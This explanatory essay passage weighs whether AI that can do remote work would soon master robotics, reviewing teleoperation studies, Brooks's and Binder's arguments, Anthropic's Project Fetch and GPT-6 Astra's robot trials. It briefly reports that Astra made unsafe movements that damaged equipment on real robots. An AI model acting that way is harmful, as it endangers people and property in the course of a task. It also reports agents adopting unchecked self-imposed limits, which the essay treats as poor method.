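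It is unclear how new these tasks were to the model. Generalist AI did not prepare its training data with them in mind, but it also did not choose tasks known to be missing from the data. The company describes this kind of learning as closer to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". Such learning may be very useful to a customer, but it is weaker evidence that the model can acquire a new skill.

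Skild AI's *Introducing S1* addresses this by testing a robot on tasks that were absent from its training data and last up to ten minutes. After watching one video of each task, the robot potted a plant, cooked pancakes, made pour-over coffee and assembled a kit. It first tried to pot the plant 11 minutes after filming of the video began. Making the coffee is a step towards Wozniak's test, but the robot had a demonstration to follow and didn't have to find its way around a stranger's kitchen.

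On Skild AI's own set of unseen tasks, S1 had a success rate of 66%. This is an average over the steps of each task, and people stepped in after failures so the robot could attempt the remaining steps. Skild AI doesn't report how often the robot finished whole tasks without help. That rate could be anywhere from 0%, if the robot failed at least one step in every attempt, to 66%, if it failed either every step or none in each attempt.

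The same experiment bears on the shortage of data. Skild AI trained two versions of the model on identical data, one to follow videos and the other to follow written instructions. With 100,000 hours of data, the version that followed written instructions completed only 9% of the steps in unseen tasks. More data helped both versions, but whether people instructed the robot by video or in writing made a much larger difference. Conventional training with enough demonstrations of a new task can still do better than a single video. Skild AI estimates that about 380 demonstrations would match the video, and training with 2,000 reached 86%.

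Physical Intelligence has tested another kind of transfer, from one robot body to another. Its model π0.7 learned to fold clothes on small, hobby-grade arms and then folded them with two industrial arms, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). The model had used the industrial arms for other tasks but had received no demonstrations of folding on them.

Generalist AI compares its result with GPT-3, the 2020 language model that could pick up a new task from an example in its prompt. GPT-3 averaged about 45% on a range of language tasks after one example. If the comparison is right, robots are about six years behind language models in this respect. But the two percentages come from different tasks, so we can't use them to judge which model learns better. A robot's physical mistakes can also be harder to undo than a wrong answer on a screen.

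Paying customers still need longer than one demonstration to teach a robot a job. Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers in October (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Its partners' robots include a wheel loader that fills dump trucks at a commercial site in Utah with nobody in the cab. The company describes much the same process for every job, in which developers collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot and use the failures to decide what to demonstrate next. Almond, a firm that wants its two-armed robot to build copies of itself, spent four days using this process to teach the robot to smooth the edges of one small part.

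## Telling a weak controller from a weak body

When a robot drops a glass, the fault may lie in its gripper or in the model that moves the gripper, and a bystander can't tell which. The simplest way to find out is to have a practised human operate the same robot. If the operator can put the glass away using the same arm, gripper and cameras, the body was good enough and the fault lay in the AI's control.

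Success rates make the comparison more exact. Suppose a person doing a set of kitchen tasks succeeds 99% of the time by hand and 80% of the time by teleoperation, which means controlling a robot from a distance. An AI model running the same robot succeeds 52% of the time. These rates are hypothetical, although Physical Intelligence's model also averaged 52% on Holson's household tasks.

The AI's success rate is 47 points below the person's rate with their own hands. To divide that gap between control and hardware, we would need to know *B*, the success rate that the best possible controller would reach with this robot, which nobody has measured. The hardware shortfall is 99 − *B*, and the control shortfall is *B* − 52. The robot succeeded 80% of the time under the operator's control, so *B* must be at least 80. The control shortfall is therefore at least 28 points, and the hardware shortfall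 is at most 19.

The 28 points are only a lower bound on the control shortfall because the operator is not the best possible controller. She may be watching through a badly placed camera and unable to feel what the gripper touches. If a better interface raised her score to 90% with no change to the robot, the control shortfall would be at least 38 points. For the same reason, the 19 points don't measure the hardware alone. Some of those failures may come from a weak grip and others from the interface, and this comparison can't separate them.

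Now suppose the AI scores 90% and the operator still scores 80%. The AI's score is now the best evidence of what the body can do, so the hardware shortfall is at most 9 points. The AI could still have a control shortfall of up to 10 points, but the comparison no longer shows one. It also doesn't show that the AI has more manual skill than the operator, who scored 99% with her own hands and may have scored lower than the AI only because of the interface.

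All these bounds assume the success rates are known exactly. If the 80% and 52% came from 25 attempts each (20 and 13 successes), the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 to 53 points. Many robot experiments have no more attempts than this.

### Operators at a distance

Nuclear laboratories began using remote manipulators in the 1940s to handle radioactive material. A technician behind thick shielding moved a pair of handles, and metal claws on the other side copied the movements. The claws were crude, but a skilled person could do useful work with them.

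In 2001, a team removed a patient's gallbladder from across the Atlantic. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reported the first randomised trial of remote surgery. Surgeons in China operated on kidneys and prostates through a robot, either from the same hospital or from 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres away. All 32 remote operations that took place succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. The one failure was due to a crushed cable, before the patient was anaesthetised. The trial shows that distance need not impair a practised operator's work much when the signal's round trip takes only 20 to 48 milliseconds. It doesn't compare a robot's body with human hands, because both groups of surgeons used the robot.

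Household and service robots offer weaker evidence. In October 2024, Tesla's humanoid Optimus served drinks at a company event. Understanding AI concludes that people were almost certainly controlling the robots remotely, and that the hardware was good enough for bartending but the software was not. In a demonstration for a Wall Street Journal reporter, an operator in a virtual-reality headset steered NEO, 1X's humanoid for the home, through loading a dishwasher, fetching a bottle from the fridge and folding laundry. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* reports that 1X's employees will also control the $20,000 robot in customers' homes to make up for its limited autonomy and teach it new tasks. These demonstrations show that the bodies can do the chores at least once, but not how reliably, because there is no count of failures.

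A few experiments have had people and AI models control the same robot and compared the results. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson et al., 2025) used a small wheeled robot with a camera and no arms. Its job was to find a package of butter, take it to someone in the building and return to its charger. Language models chose from a short list of actions, such as driving forward, taking a photo or going to a point on the map. Three people who didn't know the tasks or the building in advance chose from the same list through a web page. The people completed 95% of the tasks on average, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%.

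This comparison is unusually clean because people and models used the same interface, which the designers built to suit the models. The robot's own software handled obstacles and steering, so fine movement accounts for little of the 55-point difference. In one task, the recipient had moved from the spot marked on the map. The people always noticed and asked where to go, but no model did. "Control" in a same-body comparison therefore includes judgement as well as motor skill, and even someone who defines AGI by cognition alone should count such a failure against a system. The models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-6 Astra would do.

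On short, rehearsed tasks, AI models can control a robot almost as well as a human operator. In *Teleopit* (2026), an operator used a humanoid robot to pick up a bottle and put it in a box, succeeding in 96 of 100 attempts. Two AI models trained on recordings of those 96 successes then completed the same task in 18 and 19 of 20 attempts. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the gap.

### What a bad interface hides

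An operator's score can fall well short of what the body can do. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap on ten household tasks, including folding a towel, pouring water and scooping rice. People did the tasks by hand and then with the same pair of robot arms through four different interfaces. There were 40 attempts at each task with each method.

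| Method | Successes out of 400 | Average time to fold a towel |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 397 (99%) | 22 seconds |
| Control arms with AI guidance | 394 (98.5%) | 157 seconds |
| Control arms with force feedback | 360 (90%) | 198 seconds |
| Control arms without feedback | 328 (82%) | 179 seconds |
| Virtual reality | 309 (77%) | 234 seconds |

A tester who had only the virtual-reality equipment would have found a 22-point difference between hands and robot, and might have blamed the robot. With the best interface, the difference on the same robot is less than one point, so almost all of the 22 points came from the interface. The best interface includes an AI model, trained on earlier successes and failures, that makes the control arms harder to move in directions that tend to lead to failure. The person still makes every movement. A controller that is part person and part machine is still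 a fair test of the body, because any controller that succeeds shows what the body can do.

Even with AI guidance, however, the operators took roughly four to nine times as long as people working by hand. The success rates nearly rule out the body as the cause of failures, but they don't show how much of the slowness comes from the motors and how much from the operator's caution.

Missing touch is one reason operators are slow. In *The Missing Touch*, Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026) asked twelve people to press one of two buttons a centimetre apart, by remote control and without looking. The operators could always feel how hard the robot's finger was pushing. In one condition, a pad of 32 tiny inflating domes also reproduced the pattern of contact on their fingertip. They overshot less with this pad than with coarser feedback or no added feedback, and their movements were closer to those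 they made with a bare finger. An AI model trained on demonstrations made with the pad also succeeded more often than one trained on demonstrations made without it. A poor interface can therefore lower both scores in a same-body comparison, because it hinders the operators and the AI learns from their demonstrations.

Delay has a similar effect. In *TWIST* (Ze, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a humanoid copies the whole-body movements of a person in a motion-capture studio, about 0.9 seconds late. The operator can't see through the robot's cameras or feel what it touches. The robot can still lift a box, kick a football and dance a waltz, but an operator who tried to catch a falling cup would fail, however quick the robot's arms were.

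In *DEX-Mouse* (Koh, Jung and colleagues, 2026), an AI outperformed remote human operators. Eight people used a four-fingered robot hand to move a ball, put a nail in a hole and hammer a nail. With the hand on a robot arm, they averaged a 46% success rate across three kinds of control device. With the same hand strapped to their own forearm, they averaged 76%. Koh and colleagues then trained an AI model on demonstrations from the forearm version, using the best of the three devices. The model succeeded 90% of the time with the ball, 50% with the nail and hole, and 95% with the hammer, compared with 80%, 17.5% and 60% for remote operators using that device.

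The AI model used a different robot arm from the operators, so this isn't a strict same-body comparison, but it shows why beating a remote operator is a low bar. People with the hand on their forearm got the nail into the hole 72.5% of the time, well ahead of the model, so the hand could do more than either the model or the remote operators achieved with it. *SAPS* (2026) reports similar evidence from a real robot, where blending an operator's commands with an AI model's produced more successes than either the operator or the model alone.

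### The case against the hardware

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, has made the best-known argument that today's robot bodies are not good enough. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* starts with touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also signal stretch and force. Brooks thinks robots will need a level of touch sensing that nobody has built, even in a laboratory.

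He describes a pair of videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles, drops a match and takes four times as long. She still has feeling in the rest of her hand, so a robot with no touch sensors would be worse off. In this one case, losing touch at the fingertips made her slower and clumsier, but she could still light the match.

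The other half of Brooks's argument concerns data. In his view, speech recognition, image labelling and language models succeeded partly because engineers had already spent decades working out how to record and transmit sound, pictures and text for human use. They have done no comparable work for touch, so companies that train humanoids on videos of people's hands are leaving out the information that makes the hands skilful. Even a robot with perfect fingertips would have nothing to learn from if nobody had recorded what fingertips feel, and its failures would then come from its controller rather than its body.

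The number of receptors may soon stop being an obstacle. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a commercial robot hand with more than 1,000 touch sensors in each fingertip, which matches Brooks's figure for people. But a sensor count is little evidence of what the sensors can detect or how long they last, and a controller still has to learn to use them.

Heat is a more straightforward hardware problem. Most of the failures in TWIST came from unreliable hardware. The robot, a Unitree G1, tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous work, especially when it crouched, and then had to cool down. Unitree has since improved the design. An analyst quoted by Understanding AI said that operators in 2026 could get 5 to 15 minutes of work from a G1 before a 10-minute rest, which comes to between 2.7 and 4.8 hours of work in an eight-hour day. No operator can prevent these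 stops through skill, so a person and an AI would both fail here, and a same-body comparison would correctly point to the body.

Even so, the controller affects how hot the motors get. In TWIST, a neural network turns the operator's posture into joint commands and keeps the robot balanced, and a different network might strain the knees less. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that overheated and stopped on an outdoor course under its manufacturer's controller. In a later run with a learned controller, its hottest motor temperatures stayed between 51 and 68 °C, though cooler weather helped. The humanoid in *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026) at first fell after about 50 metres, when its motors cut out. Its team trained the controller to use less torque (turning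 force), added a limiter that slowed the robot as it got hot, and modified the hardware. The robot then ran 1,500 metres.

A slow operator can also overheat a robot. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes a four-legged robot entered in a contest for disaster-response machines. The team had 26 minutes left in its first run, plenty of time to climb the stairs by remote control. But standing on a step with one leg raised heated the motors so fast that any delay in the operator's commands would have made the robot fall, so the team didn't try. Either stronger motors or faster control could have solved the problem, and there is no correct way to divide the blame between the motors and the control.

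Heat limits also vary between designs, so the figure of five to ten minutes, which comes from one inexpensive robot, doesn't apply to humanoids in general. The arms in *RAIPAL* (2026), built for humanoids, each moved a 5-kilogram weight for 25 minutes without a break.

### What people do with a hook

One reply to Brooks is that people can do skilled work without anything like a human hand. Many people who have lost an arm use a split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid metal fingers that open when the wearer pulls a cable with the shoulder. The hook has no touch sensors, yet its users farm, weld and work in construction. A good enough controller therefore seems able to make up for a very simple hand.

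The reply refutes the claim that manual work in general requires thousands of receptors. It is less convincing as evidence about robots, because only the last few centimetres of the body are simple. The rest is a human arm, shoulder and back, which are strong, springy and don't overheat after ten minutes. The wearer feels where the arm is and, through the cable, some of the grip force. Many wearers have a second, natural hand for the delicate part of a job. They choose tools and methods that suit the hook, and they may have practised for years.

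Koh's experiment resembles a laboratory version of the hook, since it put a crude hand on a human forearm. People did much better that way than with the same hand on a robot arm, perhaps partly because they no longer had to work out how their movements would look from the robot's position. But the result does suggest that much of a prosthesis's success comes from the person's own arm. Even with a human arm and brain behind the hand, people still missed the hole with the nail 45% of the time on average across the three devices.

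The reply is weakest for work that people do by feel, such as tightening a bolt behind a panel. Hook users normally make up for missing touch by watching the hook, which they can't do when the bolt is out of sight. To test the reply properly, someone would have to give experienced hook users a fixed list of jobs, some of them hidden from view, and record their successes and times. If they failed only the hidden jobs, Brooks's claim would hold for a limited class of work but not for dexterity in general.

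Judging hardware from existing robots is also difficult because companies build bodies that current controllers can use. A contributor to the online discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* argues that perfect software could do all sorts of tasks with fairly cheap hardware, and that robots need expensive sensors, soft grippers and tidy surroundings partly because their software is poor. Poor software can also keep hardware simple, since few companies will pay for a hand with twenty joints if no model can control it. A same-body comparison evaluates only one robot, and better controllers might lead engineers to build quite different ones.

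### Simulated bodies and many bodies

Testers can also replace the real robot with a simulated one. Every controller then gets the same body, and testers can change that body more easily than they could a real one. If doubling the strength of the simulated motors doesn't raise a controller's score, weak motors weren't limiting its performance.

The method's weakness is that simulators are least accurate about contact, friction and soft materials. If a controller does well in simulation but badly on the real robot, the cause may be a fault in the body or a mistake in the simulator. *It Can Think* compares three leaderboards for robot models, including RoboLab-120, which Nvidia's staff run in simulation, and RoboArena, which uses experiments on real robots.

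Another approach is to run the same controller on different bodies. If a model fails on one robot and succeeds on several others, the first robot's body is a likely cause, though not a certain one. In *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026), a model trained to insert a pipe succeeded 93.3% of the time on one robot arm, but only once in ten attempts on a second arm of the same make and model. Small differences in calibration and set-up probably caused the failures. People could still use the second arm, and recorded 50 partial demonstrations on it in about 15 minutes.

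Trying one controller on many bodies therefore shows more about how well the controller adapts than about the quality of any one body. To find out whether a particular robot is at fault, a person still has to operate it. Koh and colleagues' control device let a person operate three different robot hands, one of them simulated, without recalibrating the device for each operator. They didn't report success rates for the other two hands, but people seem to adjust to an unfamiliar hand more easily than the pipe-fitting model adjusted to a nearly identical arm.

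### What a fair physical test would specify

Anyone who puts a physical test into a definition of AGI has to decide whether it tests the controller alone or the controller and body together. A test of both can count an overheated motor as a failure like any other. Before testing the controller alone, testers have to show that the body can do the task. The Metaculus question about the model car requires only "appropriate actuators" and doesn't specify how to check that they are appropriate.

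The check could be a trial in which practised human operators attempt every task with the chosen robot before the test. The testers would drop any task that none of the operators could do reliably. They should give the AI and the operators the same camera images and touch signals, and state how much each may practise with that robot and those objects. They must also fix the number of attempts and count a rescue by a bystander as a failure. Using two or three robots of different designs would guard against a model that has only memorised the quirks of one arm.

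The choice of interface matters just as much. On Zhou's ten tasks, an AI that succeeded 80% of the time would have beaten the operators who used virtual-reality headsets but lost by 18 percentage points to those who had AI guidance. A test that requires AI to match human operators should therefore give the operators the best interface available, and also report the scores of people doing the tasks by hand.

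Testers should base the time limit on the operators' times too. A person needs 22 seconds to fold a towel, but Zhou's fastest operators needed more than two and a half minutes with the robot. Under a one-minute limit, they would have failed, and so would any AI that was only as good as they were.

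## Whether AI that can do all remote work would soon solve robotics

A cognitive-only definition of AGI leaves out physical skills. How much this matters depends partly on how soon a system that could do all remote work would also master robots. The omission would matter little if that took a year or two, but if robots stayed clumsy for decades, the definition would leave out a large part of human ability for all that time.

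A system that could solve robotics quickly would not yet be physically competent, although it might already score well on Chollet's measure of learning efficiency.

### Binder's argument

Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) makes the case that robots would follow soon. Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses "AGI" for an AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost, and he doesn't think today's systems are close. His argument has three premises:

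1. Doing all remote work takes real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning, which means going on learning while at work.
2. A system with those skills can learn to operate most machines.
3. Suitable machines already exist, or ordinary engineering could produce them.

If all three are true, AI that can do every remote job could soon do most physical jobs too.

Binder supports the premise about remote work with the examples of mechanical engineering and animation. An engineer who designs a hinge has to predict how it will move, and an animator has to know how a body shifts its weight, but neither has to do so in a fraction of a second. Jobs such as flying a drone or steering an excavator from an office do require real-time control, so the premise depends on whether those jobs count as remote work.

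If remote work includes jobs operating machines from a distance, a system that can do all remote work can already control any machine that people control this way, and needs little more to control robots. But a definition that includes those jobs is hardly limited to cognitive work. If remote work excludes them, Binder needs another reason to expect a system that does desk work to control machines in real time. He accepts that a system could in principle handle programming and paperwork but not machinery, though he thinks technology is unlikely to develop that way. His argument is therefore strongest for definitions that already include some physical control.

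The premise about learning to operate machines rests on a comparison with people. Someone learning to operate an unfamiliar machine becomes passable within hours and proficient within months, and even the hardest physical tasks take at most several thousand hours to master. He reasons that a system as intelligent as a person should need no longer. But a person who picks up a joystick has already spent decades moving their own body and watching what happens when they push things. A system that learned mostly from text and video lacks this experience, so a few hours with the joystick may not be enough.

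Binder concedes that large models are too slow for quick, fine movements. He expects them to work with a smaller, faster controller that handles the details. Since most grasps and small adjustments last only a second or two, he thinks a simulator or a large group of robot arms could run through enormous numbers of them to train the controller.

Binder points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. Factories used them only for repetitive jobs because someone had to program every movement in advance. He thinks that simple grippers could do a lot under intelligent control, which Brooks disputes. For building sites, he relies partly on machines that don't exist yet, such as a boom lift with robot arms where the workers' basket would be. He says nobody has built them because no controller could run them. This is plausible, but he has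 not gone through the construction tasks one by one to check.

### How much work needs hands

Binder also estimated how much physical skill an automated economy would need. He imagined an economy that makes only robots, computer chips and whatever is needed to make more of them, including mines, power stations and factories. He sorted the tasks by what it would take to automate them and weighted them by the number of people who do them, using US data on what industries buy from one another and what workers do in each occupation.

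| Kind of task | Share of the work | What would replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, or work that automation makes unnecessary | Just over half | AI on a computer, or nothing |
| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% | Sensors, with AI at the controls |
| Perception, such as reading instruments and inspecting parts | 8% | Fixed sensors or a cheap drone |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% | Robots |

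About half of the manual third is factory work, which he considers the easiest part because engineers can design the building around the robots. Another 32% is outdoor work. The remaining 18%, or about 6% of all the work, is maintenance and repair, where breakdowns are rarely routine and workers often have to reach into cramped spaces.

He names several tasks that might be hard to automate even with AGI. One is routing floppy things such as car wiring, where machines can cut and splice the cables but none can lay out a whole set. Another is work by feel, such as plugging in a connector behind a flange or tightening a fastener inside a cabinet. He is also unsure about jobs that require pushing hard without something to brace against. He guesses that a few percent of tasks would be impossible for today's machines and a larger share would be awkward. He expects both shares to shrink as engineers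 design new equipment for robots to maintain, with modules that slot into place on pins.

These figures are about industry, so they understate how much a definition of AGI would leave out if it excluded physical skills. They include hardly any waiters, babysitters or people who care for the elderly, because an economy devoted to building robots doesn't need them, but tasks such as bathing a frail patient still take human skill.

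Redesigning a job also differs from learning to do it. If a new factory has open cable runs, nobody has to thread wire through a conduit. An economist can reasonably call that job automated, even though the AI still can't thread the wire. This limitation hardly matters for industrial output, but it does matter for whether the AI has the range of abilities that people have.

### Steering the robot or building its controller

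A general model could bring about skilled robots by steering them itself or by doing the research that produces a controller.

To control a robot, the model uses images from the robot's cameras to choose each movement. It needs to estimate distances and forces accurately, react in time, and detect and correct its mistakes, all with a body it may never have used before. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola compares this to puppeteering. He points out that the skill could spread very quickly. Engineers now mostly customise a model for each type of robot, which is slow. If a general model can control robots over the internet, an existing robot may need only a software update that gives the model access to its sensors and motors. Isola adds that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than those with dedicated controllers.

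In the research route, the general model writes a program or trains a smaller model, which then runs the robot alone. The general model can be slow because it doesn't control the robot as it moves. But it needs robots or a good simulator to experiment with, a way to reset the setup after each attempt, and a reliable way to tell success from failure. Most of its work is coding and analysing results, which people already do at a desk. This route could therefore succeed even if general models never became good at controlling robots directly.

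The choice of route also affects whether the model itself counts as having the skill. A model that steers a robot through a task has the skill, but a model that builds a separate controller does not gain it by doing so, just as building a violin-playing machine does not make someone a violinist. The AGI Society applied a similar rule when it declined to credit Astra with another model's proof. The distinction would matter less if a general model could produce a new controller for any task within minutes, because that would closely resemble a person learning a skill by practice.

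### Project Fetch

Anthropic has run the same robotics exercise twice, at most ten months apart, first with people and then with an AI model working alone. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the first round, held in August 2025. Eight Anthropic researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, had one day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly assigned four to work with its AI model Claude and four to work without it.

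The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's handheld controller. Then they had to connect their own computers to it, get data from its camera and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), and write a program to drive it. Finally, they had to make it find and fetch the ball without a driver.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was connecting to the robot. The other team believed wrong information online, gave up on the easiest method too early, and got stuck until the organisers gave it a hint. But the other team was faster at writing its driving program and at working out how to track the robot's position. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

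Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude came closer, since its robot could find the ball, walk to it and knock it about. But the team had trained the robot to look for a green ball, which caused problems on green artificial grass. Anthropic acknowledges that one day with two teams is a tiny sample, and that its staff were so used to working with Claude that they struggled more without it than most people would.

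Before that first round, Anthropic had checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, then its best model, could do the tasks alone. It got stuck connecting to the robot. For the second round, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to move on, but did not help with the work.

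Over three trials, Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds on the four tasks that both teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. On five tasks that only the team with Claude had finished, Opus 4.7 took about 12 minutes, compared with the team's 264. Opus 4.7 also used about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

The AI still could not get the robot to bring the ball back. It positioned the robot behind the ball to push it, but controlled the pushes poorly. People with a handheld controller and some practice had managed to nudge the ball back, correcting each time it rolled off course. Programming the robot to do this is harder than driving it, and the people who reached this step in the first round had also failed. A colleague with more robotics experience later succeeded, so the task was possible with that robot.

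Most of the tasks Opus 4.7 completed quickly were computer work, such as finding the right software library and reading a data stream. The robot's own software controlled the legs, and no task required the model to control individual joints. The results are good evidence that general models can get a robot working without an engineer, but they are much less informative about physical skill. Ilie and colleagues stress that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to make its models better at robotics, and that the improvement came from general progress.

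### General models at the controls

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested finer control by having models from several companies move a simulated arm through kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model finished 5.5% of the tasks, and many finished none. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. The models did much better when they supervised a controller already trained for the robot, but on average the controller did even better alone.

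GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, was a large improvement. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested it on the 42 simulated tasks of RoboDojo without further training. It succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, a higher rate than any of the 40 robot models on the public leaderboard, but it was given written descriptions of the tasks and those models were not. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of attempts with the same set-up.

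Astra's results varied widely with the type of task. In one task based on mahjong, it could pick out the right tile from its collection but never completed the task, while one of the robot models succeeded 90% of the time. The Galbot Team, from a Chinese robotics company, found similar contrasts in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). The table combines results from both studies.

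| Task in simulation | Source | Astra | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended tasks, such as picking up a named object | Zhang and colleagues | 31% | 2% |
| Precision tasks | Zhang and colleagues | 4% | 17% |
| Following directions through a building | Galbot Team | 92% | 72% |
| Keeping a cylinder turning in a robot hand | Galbot Team | On target 0.5% of the time | On target 77% of the time |
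| Walking through an obstacle course | Galbot Team | 0 of 5 attempts | Reached the goal |

For the RoboDojo tasks, the specialised system is DM0.5, which had the best overall score of the 40 robot models. Astra does better than the specialised systems when the hard part is understanding an instruction or finding the way, and worse when it is controlling contact or balance. In a similar test with a block instead of a cylinder, Astra never dropped the block but turned it too slowly, because it couldn't move some fingers to new positions while the others held on.

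Astra poses a difficulty for Binder's argument because it is extremely good at many kinds of computer work, including mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles, but this has not given it fine physical control. Binder can reply that his argument is about AI that can do all remote work, which Astra can't yet do. Astra's jump in performance over GPT-5.5 also suggests that general progress carries over to robots. Zhang and colleagues also found some signs that Astra can learn on the job. When they reversed the directions in which its commands moved the arm, without explaining the change, it still picked up the object in four of eight trials.

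Trials on real robots have given mixed results. Zhang and colleagues stopped theirs because Astra kept making unsafe movements, some of which damaged the equipment. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more success on five tasks with a pair of real robot arms, including standing a cup upright and spelling a word with letters. With half marks for partial success, Astra scored 88% when it watched and chose each movement, but 41% when it had to write a program in advance to run the robot. Much of its skill apparently lay in noticing and correcting mistakes. However, each task had only five test scenes when Astra chose each movement, and a typical attempt took almost 13 minutes.

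### AI agents as robotics researchers

The research route has already produced some very capable controllers for single tasks. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents read the literature, changed the training code, tested the result on real two-armed robots and used the recordings to decide what to change next. The resulting controllers succeeded 99% of the time on delicate tasks such as putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie.

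That figure allows up to eight retries. If the attempts were independent, a controller that succeeded only 44% of the time would complete a task within eight attempts 99% of the time. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from a mistake is part of the skill, which is fair, but the figure may make the controllers sound more precise than they are. People also helped the agents set up each task. They supplied examples of success and failure, and checked the routines that reset the objects and judged the outcome. The agents worked alone only after that.

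In the SEAR experiments, the agents had to learn to reset the scene themselves. Practice usually stopped after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs reached that mark, but only one of the resulting programs then succeeded in all ten scenes that a person had arranged. The agents' own resets had rarely produced difficult starting positions. When the task was to push a T-shaped block into place, for example, 6 of the 10 test scenes required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 10 of one agent's 64 practice scenes.

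The agents also made rules for themselves after a single mishap and never rechecked them. One decided that the arm could reach no further than 49 centimetres, although tilting the gripper slightly would have extended its reach to 56. The agent failed both test scenes that lay beyond its supposed limit. These mistakes come from poor experimental method, and an AI that could do all remote work, including a scientist's, should make fewer of them. They are therefore weaker evidence against Binder than Astra's trouble with the cylinder.

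Human judgement still helps elsewhere in the process. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes a system in which agents train, test and improve a robot's controller without supervision. In the one case measured, the system was no better than a person at choosing which version of the controller to keep.

### Objections from practice and data

Several objections to Binder's argument target the premise that a system with the right cognitive skills can learn to operate machines. One is that robots have to practise in real time.

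*Embodied First Exam*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), tests AI agents on simulated robot tasks, which they can attempt by steering the robot, writing a program for it or training a controller. On 391 hard tasks, Astra succeeded 28% of the time when it had only the robot's sensors and usually couldn't start again. Telling it exactly where every object was raised this to 45%, letting it go back and retry as often as it liked raised it to 53%, and doing both raised it to 68%. Retrying helped more than knowing the objects' exact positions, but it is expensive on a real robot. In the SEAR experiments, practice even wore through the pads on the grippers.

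The usual reply is to use more robots. When Xiao and colleagues went from one robot to eight, the time needed to learn to push the T-shaped block fell from about five hours to two. The gain was useful but far less than eightfold, partly because the agents spent more time reading about one another's experiments. A better reply is that a robot's skill can be copied. A human apprentice's years of practice train only one person, but a controller that took a year to train could run on every robot of the same type the next day. Slow practice therefore delays the first skilled robot but adds little further delay for later ones.

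Simulated practice would avoid most of the delay, but simulators are least reliable at modeling contact between objects. All three coding agents in ENPIRE learned to push the block in simulation, but two failed with a real one because friction and the robot's own movements varied between attempts. One reply is that building a better simulator is desk work, involving physics and programming, so an AI that could do all desk work might be able to build one. That may still be hard. The SEAR team taught a real robot hand to type and later had difficulty building an accurate simulation of it.

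Another objection is that robots have too little data to learn from. Astra's lead on RoboDojo suggests that general training can make up for some of this shortage, but its 4% score on precision tasks suggests that it can't yet do so fully.

Agents can also produce training data themselves. In the SEAR experiments, Claude Opus 5 wrote programs to control simulated robots, recorded the successful attempts and used them to train a robot model. In the hardest group of tasks, the trained model succeeded 94% of the time on tasks with at least 300 recordings and 21% of the time on tasks with fewer than 50. The tasks with few recordings were probably also harder, so the shortage of data may not explain the whole difference.

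This method is limited because an agent has to succeed at a task sometimes before it can record any successes. The programs failed every test on 11 tasks, and the trained model succeeded at least once on only two of them. Self-generated data seems to help make an unreliable skill reliable, but it is much less help with a skill the agent doesn't have at all.

### The objection from speed

One objection to the premise that remote work already includes the necessary skills is that a system could be excellent at office work without being capable of fast control, which most office work doesn't involve. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested could produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The Galbot Team reports that Astra needed 250 decisions for 30 seconds of walking, and that each took about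 40 seconds. The simulation had to be paused while Astra made these decisions, for a total of about 2.8 hours.

Faster computers would narrow this gap, but the research route may avoid it. In *Embodied First Exam*, Astra attempted 54 tasks both with the simulation paused for its decisions and with the clock running. It solved 23 with the pauses and 17 without them. The drop is modest for such a slow model because agents working against the clock nearly always wrote a program to control movement.

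The hardest control problem was a football match between humanoid robots, which the agents had to control joint by joint. They won only when they used a trained controller. They won four of 20 attempts when they had a graphics processor, software for training a controller by trial and error, and an example of how to use it. Without this equipment, they wrote the walking movements themselves and won none of 20 attempts. The two versions of the match also differed in other ways, so the equipment may not be the only reason for the difference.

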